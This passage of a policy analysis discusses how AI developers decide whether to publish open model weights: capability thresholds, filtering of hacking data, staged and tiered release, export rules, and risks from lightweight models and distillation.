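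OpenAI considered its own threshold and the abilities of existing open models when it decided to publish gpt-oss. Under DeepSeek's system, the version OpenAI altered for its worst-case test would have been near the border between L1 and L2 in biology. OpenAI's reasoning has the same weakness as DeepSeek's levels, because the next developer can now count gpt-oss among the existing models.

Chinese developers have recently concentrated on the risk of hacking. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general programming material. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Its failure rate therefore doubled. This is encouraging, because it was unclear whether a developer could filter out hacking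 knowledge without ruining a model's programming ability. But a user with suitable data might be able to train the skill back in, and this comparison can't show how hard that would be.

K3.1 Pro is also an example of a small step, since it was better at hacking than its predecessor even with the filtering. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." That allows open models to keep improving until they match the best closed ones, which is where DeepSeek's L3 begins. DeepSeek would require extra checks much earlier, as soon as a model matched the best open one.

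Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Z.ai instead used its findings to warn organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. This gave defenders a chance to fix those flaws before attackers got the model, though the warnings could cover only known flaws.

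Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. This prevents people from downloading the model, which filtering does not. It also lets Alibaba charge for every use, so safety may not have been the main reason.

These companies may be anticipating the law as well as acting on their own concerns. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Language models that officials consider "world-leading" could also face limits on their use abroad. If the final rules treat posting weights for worldwide download as an export, developers will have to hold back some weights even if their own policies would allow release.

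### Staged and tiered release

In a staged release, a developer makes the same model available to more people over time. It might start with a few outside testers, then offer the model as a hosted service, and publish the weights last. The hosted stage lets the developer see how customers try to use the model and halt the release if something goes wrong. It can also give defenders time to use the model on their own software.

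The planned stages have been short so far, at eleven days for Kimi K3 and a week for Inkling 2 Small. That may be long enough to run a set of tests, but not for most hospitals or small firms to repair their systems. Criminals who expect the weights soon also have little reason to reveal their plans on a monitored service. Under its policy, DeepSeek should consider staged release at L2, but the policy sets no minimum period.

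Tiered release means varying the degree of access by model or by group of users. The Centre for Future Generations, which proposes such a system, found large differences in safety practices between developers and countries and no widely adopted standard for deciding when to publish weights. Without a common standard, the most permissive capable developer determines what everyone can download. If DeepSeek holds back a model and a competitor publishes a similar one a month later, DeepSeek loses customers and delays public access to such a model by only a month.

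Companies could share a standard without agreeing on everything. For instance, they could use the same tests and red lines while each keeping its own committee. One company's reckless release would then visibly breach the standard instead of quietly becoming the new basis for comparison.

### What release rules can do about lightweight models

Alibaba withheld the weights of its flagship model but still publishes small models. According to TechNode, it released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December. By Alibaba's naming convention, the model has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them per token. At 4 bits each, the weights occupy about 17.5 GB, and the processor reads about 1.5 GB of them for each token. An ordinary desktop with 32 GB of memory could therefore run the model at up to 60 tokens a second without a graphics card.

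A small model will rarely match the best open model in any risk area, so DeepSeek's policy would nearly always place it at L1. Comparing the two models this way assumes that anyone who can use the small one can use the best open one just as well. That is roughly true of governments and large criminal groups, which can rent servers, but not of someone with only a home computer. That person gains nothing from the release of Kimi K3's weights but might gain a lot from a small model with most of K3's hacking ability.

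A developer could correct this by also comparing each model with the best one that runs on similar hardware. If the best open model of any size scored 60 in hacking, the best lightweight one 40 and a new lightweight one 50, the new model would be at L1 by DeepSeek's method but L2 among models of its size. Many harmless small models would also set records in their class, so the developer would need to exempt models below a fixed level of ability to avoid wasting the committee's time.

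Rules for large models can also affect small ones through distillation, in which a small model is trained on a large model's output. A large model with no knowledge of biological weapons can't pass that knowledge on. Holding back only the large model's weights gives less protection, because others can still train on text from a hosted service, and preventing this depends on the provider detecting it.

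DeepSeek's policy would still provide some useful information about lightweight models. 观察者网 reports that every model intended for download, including those at L1, must go through the tests without filters. If DeepSeek published its small models' scores in the same form each time, outsiders could track how quickly dangerous abilities reach models that run on home computers, which hardly anyone has measured. The scores would not cover versions modified by other people, who can fine-tune a DeepSeek model and upload the result without asking DeepSeek's committee.
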